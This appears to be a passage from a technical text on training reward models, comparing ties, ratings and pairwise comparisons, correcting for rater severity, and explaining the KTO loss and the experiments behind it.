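Tie handling made no consistent difference in *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), which used comparisons to train models that predict the next state of a game or puzzle. It compared discarding ties with labelling them 0.5, for two ways of choosing pairs in three environments. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, keeping ties cut the error from 0.115 to 0.086 with evenly sampled starting positions, but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 when sampling focused on positions where the model was uncertain. Most differences were within the margin of error. A program supplied the labels and called a tie only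 when two predictions were exactly equally wrong, so the results are weak evidence about human raters, who may call a tie whenever the difference falls below some threshold.

A developer without tie labels can also try to infer them. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each existing label as possibly correct, reversed or a tie, and weighs these possibilities using the model's implied reward gap between the two responses. A gap near the running average counts as evidence for a tie. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the method's average win rate against ordinary DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

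That average doesn't isolate the effect of ties, because the method also reverses labels it classifies as wrong. Its ties include pairs on which the model has too little evidence to choose. A rater may have seen a real difference in such a pair that the model hasn't learned yet, and treating the pair as a tie would slow that learning.

### Testing a reward model on ties

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't show whether a reward model scores equally good answers differently, because every test pair has a winner. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a subset of questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one. The benchmark also checks whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

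The spread matters because training amplifies it. If a reward model scores "red" half a point above "blue", then with $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal trained model's odds of saying "red" instead of "blue" rise by a factor of about 150. Such a model would answer correctly but lose nearly all its variety. Factual lists are an easy case because anyone can verify that the answers are equally correct. There is no answer key for comparing two essays with different virtues, so testing them requires several raters per pair.

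### Finding out what raters mean by a tie

A rating form can separate the different meanings of a tie by replacing "about equal" with three options: "equally good or bad", "each is better in a different way" and "I can't tell". Half-win labels or a tie model suit pairs marked equally good or bad. Pairs in which each response is better in a different way need a score for each quality, or a decision by the developer about which quality matters more. Pairs the rater can't judge should stay out of training until someone with more expertise has judged them.

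Developers can also ask raters which response they would choose if they had to, which discourages them from using ties to avoid a choice but keeps the tie on record. Under the Rao-Kupper model with $\nu = 3$, a rater who calls a tie at a true gap of 2 would pick the better response 69% of the time. If several raters' forced picks agree more often than chance, their ties contain a usable preference. If the picks split evenly, the pair may be equal or the raters may all be missing the same thing, so an expert should check a sample before the developer trains the gap toward zero.

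## Asking for a rating of each response

A tie shows that two responses are about equally good, but not whether either is good. With ratings, the rater scores one response at a time on a fixed scale. If 4 out of 5 means "good" on every prompt, the scores measure absolute quality, which plain comparisons don't, and a developer can use them to filter out weak responses or find topics on which the model averages only 2.

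Ratings also cover a set of responses with fewer labels. Rating five responses to a prompt takes five labels, while comparing every pair takes ten. But these advantages depend on raters meaning roughly the same thing by a 4, and raters often use scales differently.

### Training on scores

The simplest reward model predicts the score itself. If a rater gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $s$, training minimises

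$$L_{\text{score}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - s)^2\big]$$

The best prediction under this loss is the average score. If half the raters give a response 2 and half give it 4, the reward model should predict 3. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) uses a variant that rescales ratings to between 0 and 1 and passes the reward through the logistic function to keep predictions in the same range.

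Squared error treats the points of the scale as evenly spaced, so moving from 1 to 2 counts as much as moving from 4 to 5. That is wrong if raters save the 1 for dangerous answers and give a 5 to anything without an obvious fault. An ordered-category model learns the spacing from the data. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use one from Rasch measurement theory, a tradition in the design of tests and questionnaires. With a single question per response, it is

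$$\ln\frac{P(s = k)}{P(s = k-1)} = r(x,y) - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the threshold for giving a $k$ instead of a $k-1$, and $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, which is higher for raters who give lower scores. The loss is the negative log probability of the score the rater gave. Sachdeva and Boudol apply the model to ratings of hateful comments, but it is not specific to that subject.

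### Generous and strict raters

Suppose a generous rater scores a poor response and a strict rater scores a good response to the same prompt. The dataset contains only these two scores.

| | Poor response | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Generous rater | **4** | would give 5 |
| Strict rater | would give 2 | **3** |

A reward model trained on the pooled scores learns that the poor response is better. Either rater would have chosen the good response in a comparison, because a rater's generosity applies to both responses and cancels out.

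In a large dataset, these differences partly average out if raters receive responses at random, because generous and strict raters score similar mixtures of responses. They add noise but don't favour any kind of response. The problem is worse when the assignment isn't random. If strict specialists score the medical answers and generous generalists score casual conversation, the reward model will learn to score medical answers lower.

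The usual remedy is to normalise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the generous rater averages 4.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the 4 becomes −0.67. If the strict rater averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 3 becomes +0.63 and correctly ranks above the generous rater's 4.

Normalising removes the absolute level that motivated the ratings, because a score of zero now means "average for what this rater saw" rather than "acceptable". If the model improves between two batches and the developer normalises each batch separately, the improvement disappears from the data. The developer can avoid this by having every rater score the same small set of responses, using those scores to estimate each rater's severity, and then converting all the scores to one scale.

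The severity term in the Rasch model has the same effect. If the poor response has a reward of 0 and the good one a reward of 2, the raters' severities are −2 and +2, and the four thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, then the most likely scores are the four in the table. But the two observed scores alone also fit a model in which the raters are equally severe and the poor response is better, so the severities have to be estimated from other ratings.

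Some distortions survive both remedies. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider raters who, on average, report the square of the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An improvement from 0.8 to 1 looks nine times as large as one from 0 to 0.2. The order of the responses is preserved, but trade-offs between prompts are distorted, and shifting or stretching the scores can't correct this because the distortion is nonlinear. Ji and colleagues prove that comparisons have better guarantees than ratings when this kind of bias is extreme. When they assume that comparisons suffer from equally strong bias and noise, this provable advantage disappears. The theory therefore favours comparisons only if people are less biased when they compare responses than when they rate them.

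### What descriptions of the scale can fix

Developers can also describe each point on the scale, for example by telling raters that a 2 means "contains a serious error". This settles questions that raters would otherwise answer for themselves, such as how much a missing source should lower the rating. Raters may still not use every point as intended.

The hate-speech survey that Sachdeva and Boudol study shows how a scale can fail. Most of its questions offered five answers, but the survey's creators found that human raters didn't use the answers about genocide in a consistent order, and merged them into two. Sachdeva and Boudol then gave the original questions to nine AI models. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the fitted thresholds were out of order, so at least one answer was not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness.

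The models nevertheless agreed well with each other on most questions. On violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that all the points on a five-point scale are usable.

AI raters differ in severity too. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to need stronger evidence before calling a comment hateful. Replacing an AI rater with a newer one partway through a project will probably change how severe the ratings are.

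### Ratings and comparisons of translations

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested the common belief that people compare more reliably than they rate. They took 400 pairs of German-to-English translations of TED talks. Sixteen students scored the 800 translations one at a time, from "very bad" to "very good", and 14 others compared the pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Some items appeared twice to check whether raters gave consistent answers.

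| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| The same, after normalising each rater | 0.282 | not applicable |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent raters | 0.506 (8 raters) | 0.391 (5 raters) |
| Reward model's correlation with translation quality | 0.219 | 0.131 |
| Translation score after reinforcement learning (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

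The two formats were about equally reliable. Raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing responses than when rating them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Every point on the rating scale had a verbal label, but normalising the ratings still raised agreement, so the labels hadn't removed raters' personal habits in using the scale.

The better results from training on ratings are harder to interpret. Kreutzer and colleagues averaged about 15 normalised ratings per translation, which would cancel most of the differences between raters. A developer with one rating per response can't do this. Kreutzer and colleagues also trained reward models on automatic quality scores in place of human labels, and the gap between the formats was even larger (0.257 for ratings and 0.131 for comparisons). That gap can't come from people being better at rating, because no human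 made the labels. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that the simulated comparisons were less expressive, and that the comparison models overfitted the small dataset.

The study is still a useful correction to the case for comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) points out that researchers had promoted comparisons for training summarisation models without checking how reliable the labels were.

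### Two formats on the same responses

To study the question in chatbots, Bansal and colleagues sampled five responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, for each of about 5,200 instructions. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate 24,600 responses from 1 to 7, which cost $150, and to compare 46,500 pairs, which cost $600. They gave it each pair in both orders and counted the pair as equal if the model's choice changed with the order. People supplied another 6,000 labels, with four people labeling each item.

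To compare the formats, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences, treating the response with the higher score as preferred and equal scores as a tie. The table gives the share of all pairs in each category.

| Ratings and comparisons | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both equal | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
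| Different ratings, but a tie in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's main finding is that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. In most of these disagreements, the two responses tied in one format but not in the other. The two formats favored opposite responses much less often.

Even so, the agreement is low. The two sets of labels matched on 40.6% of pairs for people and 42% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Unrelated labels with the same overall shares of ties and wins would have matched on about 33% and 38%.

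The format may not be the cause, though. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the human columns of their ratings-against-comparisons table the same way gives 63.1%. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, but they suggest switching formats caused about as much disagreement as switching people. All five responses to an instruction came from one small model, so many pairs were probably close. Bansal and colleagues found that the inconsistent pairs were the closer ones.

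They also looked for differences in what raters valued. In one example, the people comparing two responses preferred the one with denser information, while the people rating it marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions. In another, denser responses got higher ratings, while the people comparing responses chose based on accuracy. Raters may well weigh qualities differently in the two formats, but these examples don't show a consistent difference.

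### When the evaluation format changes the winner

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, leaving out ties. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People judged the selected responses against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by rating them separately. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

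| How people judged | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two answers | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Rating each answer separately | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good as training on ratings when the evaluation uses comparisons, but slightly worse when it uses ratings. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

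Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point lead in the second row could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared when people rated the answers. Equal ratings may explain part of this, since an evaluation with many ties has less power to distinguish two models. The result doesn't seem to depend on the training loss, because converting the ratings into pairs before training led to the same inconsistency.

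A developer who evaluates models using only ratings or only comparisons risks favouring the model trained on data in that format. Testing both models in both formats takes more work, but it shows whether an improvement depends on the evaluation format.

### Later tests with stronger judges

The models in this experiment date from 2022 and 2023. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check with newer AI judges on 650 questions. In the easy set, the six answers to each question came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from one capable model. Each judge scored every answer twice, and a pair counted as consistent if the answer with the higher average score also won the comparison. GPT-5-Chat, the most consistent judge, was consistent on 77.7% of pairs in the easy set and 41.5% in the hard set.

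People struggled with the hard set as well, even within a single format. When Feng and colleagues showed a pair to two people in opposite orders, their answers conflicted 14.5% of the time on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard one. This supports the view that much of the inconsistency Bansal and colleagues found came from close pairs.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistency is often harmless, because the closest pairs matter least for recovering a ranking. That is reassuring for a leaderboard of models but less so for training, where the reward model has to choose between several responses from the same model, as in the hard set.

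In a matched test, HelpSteer2-Preference found ratings and graded comparisons about equally useful for training a reward model. Taken together, the later work does not support the claim that ratings are unusable, or the conclusion drawn from the translation study that they are easier to learn from than comparisons.

### Converting ratings into pairs

Developers who collect ratings often turn them into pairs so that they can use DPO or a Bradley-Terry loss. This conversion loses information mainly when two responses have equal scores. In the human data from Bansal and colleagues, 40.8% of pairs had equal ratings, but raters who compared those same pairs directly picked a winner in two-thirds of them. Dropping equal-scored pairs discards these preferences, and treating the pairs as ties trains the reward gap between the two responses toward zero.

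The pairs are also less informative than you would expect from their number. Five ratings produce up to ten pairs, but if a rater mistakenly scores one response too high, the error can affect all four pairs that contain it. A pair built from two raters' scores can also have the wrong winner, as in the example of the generous and strict raters. Building each pair from a single rater's scores avoids that error.

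AI judges give equal scores especially often. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had AI judges rate each response ten times and found that at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the judge's most common score. Two of the judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to responses that had lost a comparison.

One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined this averaging with a finer scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Equal scores counted as a conflict when the comparison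 picked a winner, so some of the drop follows automatically from having fewer equal scores.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and AI judges agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5, so a finer scale isn't always better. A good compromise may therefore be to use a short scale and average its scores, weighted by the probability the AI judge gives each one. This isn't possible with human raters, who give only one number.

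### Converting comparisons into scores

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons gives every response a score, but the score has no absolute level and its units reflect how consistently raters choose, so it isn't a rating. Suppose a rater gives one response a 3 and the model scores a second response 1.4 units higher. The second response could deserve a 3.5 or a 5, depending on how many Bradley-Terry units make up one point on the rating scale. The developer needs ratings of at least two responses of different quality to estimate that conversion, and at least one rating for each prompt to set the level.

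Scores derived from comparisons can also be worse than direct ones. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) looked at pairs of texts where a language model's direct scores disagreed with Bradley-Terry scores from human comparisons about which text ranked higher. Four independent annotators sided with the direct scores in all but one of the cases where they found a winner. This isn't a clean test of the formats, because the direct scores came from a model and the comparisons came from people.

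A developer with both ratings and comparisons can use one to correct the other. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, found that an AI model's scores for robot videos and answers about them reversed its own comparisons in 20.15% of training pairs. They kept the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to remove the reversals. Suppose four videos, ordered from worst to best by the comparisons, have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up to get 1, 3, 3 and 5.

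The repair removes the conflict, but it also erases the difference between the two middle videos, even though one of them won the comparison. It assumes, too, that the comparisons are right. The finished reward model scored 10 points above an earlier open model on the project's benchmark, but the earlier model was trained only on scores, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the repair.

### When to fit differences instead of scores

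Even with numerical ratings in hand, a developer can train the reward model to predict the difference between two scores. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, work out when this helps. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt with scores $s$ and $s'$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y') - (s - s')\big)^2\Big]$$

It has the same form as the loss that Whitfill and Slocum use for payments. Lee and colleagues assume that each score is the sum of three parts:

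$$s = f(x,y) + b(x) + \text{noise}$$

The reward model can learn $f$, which depends on the response. The offset $b$ can take any value, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the differences between those responses.

A rater's severity can be part of this offset if one rater scores all the responses to a prompt. In the earlier example, the generous rater would score the two responses 5 and 4 and the strict rater 3 and 2, a difference of 1 in both cases. If the strict rater scores only the better response and the generous rater only the worse one, the difference is −1 and the model learns the wrong order. Giving all of a prompt's responses to one rater adds no cost and makes this method much more reliable.

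Their main theorem covers a reward model chosen from $m$ candidates, trained on $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ scored responses each, or $N = N_x N_a$ scores in all. The error is the average squared error in the predicted rewards, after subtracting each prompt's average from both the predictions and the true rewards. Leaving out constant factors, it is with probability at least $1-\delta$ no more than

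$$\text{fitting scores:}\quad \varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\ln\frac{m}{\delta}$$

$$\text{fitting differences:}\quad \left(\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}\right)\ln\frac{m}{\delta}$$

Here $F$ is the largest reward that any candidate can predict, $R$ is the largest possible score, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. $\varepsilon$ is the best candidate's squared error in predicting true scores, including their offsets. It is positive if no candidate can reproduce the offsets, and more data doesn't shrink it, but fitting differences removes it. The $FR$ term also shrinks with the total number of scores instead of the number of prompts, which matters when the offsets make scores much larger than the differences worth learning.

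These are upper limits on the error, so a better limit doesn't prove a better result in every case. But Lee and colleagues also construct an example in which a method that fits scores keeps choosing worse responses, while one that fits differences almost always finds the best ones once there are enough prompts.

For linear reward models, neither fitting scores nor fitting differences is always better. Suppose ordinary responses have a reward of $\theta$ and a rare kind has a reward of $2\theta$. Every score helps to estimate $\theta$, but a difference helps only when the pair contains one response of each kind. If 1% of responses are of the rare kind, only about 2% of pairs are mixed in this way. Fitting differences then discards most of the evidence, with no benefit if there are no offsets to remove.

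A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses each showed this trade-off. Without offsets, fitting scores chose better responses than fitting differences in every run where the two methods had any informative pairs to learn from. Once the offsets were large enough, fitting differences chose better ones.

In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used three existing reward models to score 1,000 Llama responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then trained linear models to pick the best response. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, fitting differences was significantly better for all three sources of scores. At 512 responses, it cut the shortfall from the best available reward by 10% to 24%. Few developers could pay people to rate 64 responses to one prompt, so this result mostly concerns AI raters. The scores also lacked the habits and mistakes of human raters.

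Score differences, like plain comparisons, don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. A developer who wants to filter responses by a threshold therefore still needs to fit the scores themselves, either alone or with a combined loss on scores and differences.

### Learning a rating scale from comparisons

It is also possible to train a model that outputs ratings mostly from comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has a language model read a response and takes the probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as a distribution over ratings. If $p_A(s)$ is the probability that response $A$ deserves the rating $s$, the probability that $A$ beats $B$ is

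$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_B(t)$$

Suppose the model assigns response $A$ equal chances of deserving a 6 or an 8, and response $B$ equal chances of deserving a 5 or a 7. An 8 beats both of $B$'s possible ratings and a 6 beats only the 5, so $A$ wins with probability 0.75. Training raises the preferred response's probability of winning, which moves its predicted ratings up and the other response's down. The final reward for each response is its average predicted rating. Using the most likely rating instead lowered accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties.

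Training on comparisons alone doesn't make ratings from 1 to 9 absolute, because even when both responses are excellent, it pushes the rating of the less preferred one toward 1. The paper therefore adds a label of good, normal or bad to each response, and trains the model to rate good responses 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3. When both responses in a pair are good, the model is trained to rate the preferred one higher while keeping both between 7 and 9. Pairs without these labels can stay in the training set.

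On the same 32-billion-parameter model, the rating distribution scored 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than a Bradley-Terry loss across the benchmarks. On general data, the quality labels raised average ranking accuracy on three benchmarks only slightly, from 68.5 to 68.9. An AI model had produced most of those labels, with light correction by people. On role-playing dialogue, where people labelled quality more carefully, the gain was larger, from 68.1 to 70.2.

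The labels had a larger effect on the absolute level of the scores. The paper measured how far the model's confidence in its good, normal and bad categories differed from how often it was right, and the labels cut the average gap from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In a separate test on 100 excellent and 100 poor responses chosen by experts, the model without quality labels put most of them on the correct side of 5. With the labels, the excellent responses scored in the top range and the poor ones in the bottom range.

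This makes three quality labels an easy addition to a comparison for a developer who needs a threshold. The labels are still ratings on a three-point scale, so a generous rater may call a response "normal" when a strict rater would call it "bad". The raters therefore need a shared set of examples to show where each rater separates one label from the next.

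## Training on unpaired good and bad labels

A good/bad label is a rating on a two-point scale. It gives the least information of any rating, but it's the easiest label to collect because nobody has to find or read a second response to the same prompt. Some of these labels, such as whether a program passes its tests, don't require a human rater.

DPO can't train directly on unpaired good and bad labels because its loss compares two responses to the same prompt. KTO can use these labels because it compares each response with an average instead.

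### How KTO scores a response

KTO starts from the implied reward, but leaves out the factor $\beta$ that DPO includes:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

An implied reward of 10 means the trained model is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce the response. Ratios this large are common for long responses, because small changes in the probability of each word multiply.

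The next step is to decide whether 10 is high or low. DPO would compare it with the implied reward of the other response in the pair. KTO compares it with a reference point $z_0$, the average implied reward of the responses that the model being trained would write. This average equals the model's KL divergence from the reference model, so it measures how far training has moved the model from the reference model.

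Sampling new responses to compute $z_0$ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the batch of $m$ examples at hand. They pair the first prompt with the second response, the second prompt with the third response, and so on, with the last prompt getting the first response:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_\theta(x_i, y_{i+1})\Big), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

Three mismatched pairs with implied rewards of 3, −1 and 4 give a reference point of 2, their average. Matched pairs would estimate the average poorly, because people often pick those responses as clear examples of good or bad answers, and their implied rewards are unusually large. The mismatched estimate is also biased, but it needs only one extra pass through the model.

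KTO then turns the distance from the reference point into a value:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples count. The loss is the average shortfall from the highest possible value, where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the example's label:

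$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

The S-shaped curve comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from that point. Kahneman and Tversky described this with a power function, but it was numerically unstable in training, so KTO uses the logistic function instead.

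The loss also makes sense without the psychology. When both weights are 1, it equals the probability that a classifier would assign to the wrong label if its log-odds for "good" were $\beta(r_\theta - z_0)$. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the curve for how people judge text almost certainly differs from one fitted to monetary gambles.

They also argue that the reference point stops the model from raising the implied reward of good examples in a crude way. Suppose training makes a whole style of writing more likely, which adds 8 to both a good example's implied reward and the reference point. The difference between them stays the same, and so does the value. The model gains only by learning what sets the good example apart. This pressure is indirect, because each update treats $z_0$ as a constant and the loss therefore doesn't directly reduce the drift.

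### Which examples KTO ignores

The table shows results from the formula with $\beta = 0.1$, a reference point of 2 and both weights set to 1. The slope shows how strongly training pushes the implied reward up for a good example or down for a bad one.

| Implied reward | Value if labelled good | Value if labelled bad | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
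| 10 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.021 |
| 60 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

A good example with an implied reward of 10 has a value of 0.69 and a slope of 0.021, close to the maximum. At 60, the slope is nearly zero because the model has already learned the example. At −60, the slope is also nearly zero, even though the model has the example badly wrong. By contrast, when a pair is in the wrong order by 60, DPO has a slope of 0.1, about 500 times as large as the slope at −60.

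KTO ignores a single "good" label on a response that the rest of the dataset has trained the model to avoid. This is useful if the label is a mistake, and it may well be a misclick. But the label could also be right, for example if the response correctly answers a question that most of the data gets wrong. KTO ignores the label in that case too, because its loss doesn't distinguish correct labels from mistaken ones.

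A response of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) reaches an implied reward of −60 when the probability of each token falls by an average of only 18%. Long responses therefore reach the flat parts of the curve sooner than short ones.

All examples start out equal because every implied reward is zero before training. Some lose influence under KTO only as training on the others changes the model. Lowering $\beta$ delays this. At a log-ratio of −60, the slope is 91% of its maximum with $\beta = 0.01$, but less than 1% with $\beta = 0.1$.

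Scoring each response separately has another advantage. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) point out in *SLIME* that a pairwise loss such as DPO's can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. In KTO, if the reference point doesn't change, a good response that loses probability always has a lower value.

### Settings and weights

The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, affected KTO's results more than any other setting. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times the usual rate for DPO at 8 billion parameters, and going lower for smaller models and higher for larger ones. If the implied rewards of good and bad examples both fall during training, the rate is probably too high.

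They suggest a $\beta$ of 0.1 in most cases, a lower value for a model that has already trained on the same data, and up to 0.5 for a very capable reference model. Batches should contain 8 to 128 examples.

The weights matter most when one label is much more common than the other. Writing $n_D$ and $n_U$ for the numbers of good and bad examples, the rule is

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; 1.5$$

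With one good example for every ten bad ones, each good example should count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one, so that the total weight of the good examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. This rule is based on experiments, in which a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on a mixture of human-feedback datasets and 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings from GPT-4. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for a task such as preventing toxic text, where avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing excellent ones.

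These choices can matter as much as the choice between KTO and DPO. In one experiment with balanced data, halving the weight on good examples cut the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5.

By default, KTO has no loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, although its name suggests that it does. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses loss aversion to explain KTO and says that a thumbs-down should push the model harder than a thumbs-up. But the default weights it gives are both 1, so a good and a bad example at the same distance from the reference point push equally hard. The recommended rule for setting the weights slightly favours good examples.

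### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO and DPO on seven models from two older families, Pythia and Llama, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against reference answers from the datasets. When both methods followed a round of imitation training, they performed about equally well. Without that round, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia. DPO models trained without the imitation round tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation.

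The most quoted result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. The last column gives the results for KTO trained on only one of the two responses to each prompt, which halved the data.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
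| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (wins judged by GPT-4) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

Changing the loss produced a striking 13.5-point gain on GSM8K, but the gains in the other rows are smaller, and standard KTO did worse than DPO on TydiQA. Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit a test on 200 questions rather than the full 1,319. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between 53.5 and 40.0 would still be fairly clear, but not the one between 53.5 and 50.0. DPO also barely changed the model on most of these tests, so better settings for DPO might have closed some of the gap.

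In one comparison, human annotators judged answers to 214 conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's own answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model's answer, a statistically significant difference.

Nearly all of the good and bad labels in these experiments came from splitting comparisons. The winner of each pair was labeled good and the loser bad, whatever their actual quality. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive, and they ran two checks on whether KTO depended on the pairs. One was the test with one response per prompt. In the other, they randomly discarded up to 90% of the good examples and gave the rest more weight. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still beat its DPO counterpart, even though most of its bad examples no longer had a matching good one.

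These checks show that the loss works without both halves of a pair and handles unbalanced data well. They are much weaker evidence of how KTO performs on labels that were unpaired from the start, because each rater had still seen two responses and called one good because it was better than the other. A rater who sees only one response has to judge it by their own standard.

Discarding examples at random also keeps the mix of prompt topics the same for good and bad labels. In real use the mix usually differs, because a model gets more bad labels on the topics it handles worst.

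### When raters contradict each other

The other theoretical argument for KTO concerns disagreement among raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response $A$, 40% prefer $B$, and the reference model is 100 times as likely to produce $B$. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal DPO training multiplies the odds of $A$ against $B$ by about 58, so the trained model still produces $B$, the minority's choice, more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, every KTO update raises the odds of the majority's choice.

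The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets DPO's end point against KTO's direction of travel. DPO also moves towards $A$, and then stops once the gap in implied reward matches the win rate. KTO has no such stopping point. Suppose a share $p$ of raters call a response good and the rest call it bad. Writing $u = \beta(r_\theta - z_0)$, the expected loss is

$$p\,\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) + (1-p)\,\lambda_U\,\sigma(u)$$

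With equal weights and a fixed reference point, this loss keeps falling as $u$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half. It therefore favors raising $u$ without limit both for a response that 51% of raters like and for one that 99% like. A short training run will still separate them, because the gradient at the same $u$ is 49 times as large for the second response. But the loss has no finite optimum that reflects the strength of the preference, whereas an ordinary classifier loss is lowest when the log-odds equal $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is 0.04 for the first response and 4.6 for the second. KTO therefore loses some of the information about preference strength that developers can recover from how often raters agree.

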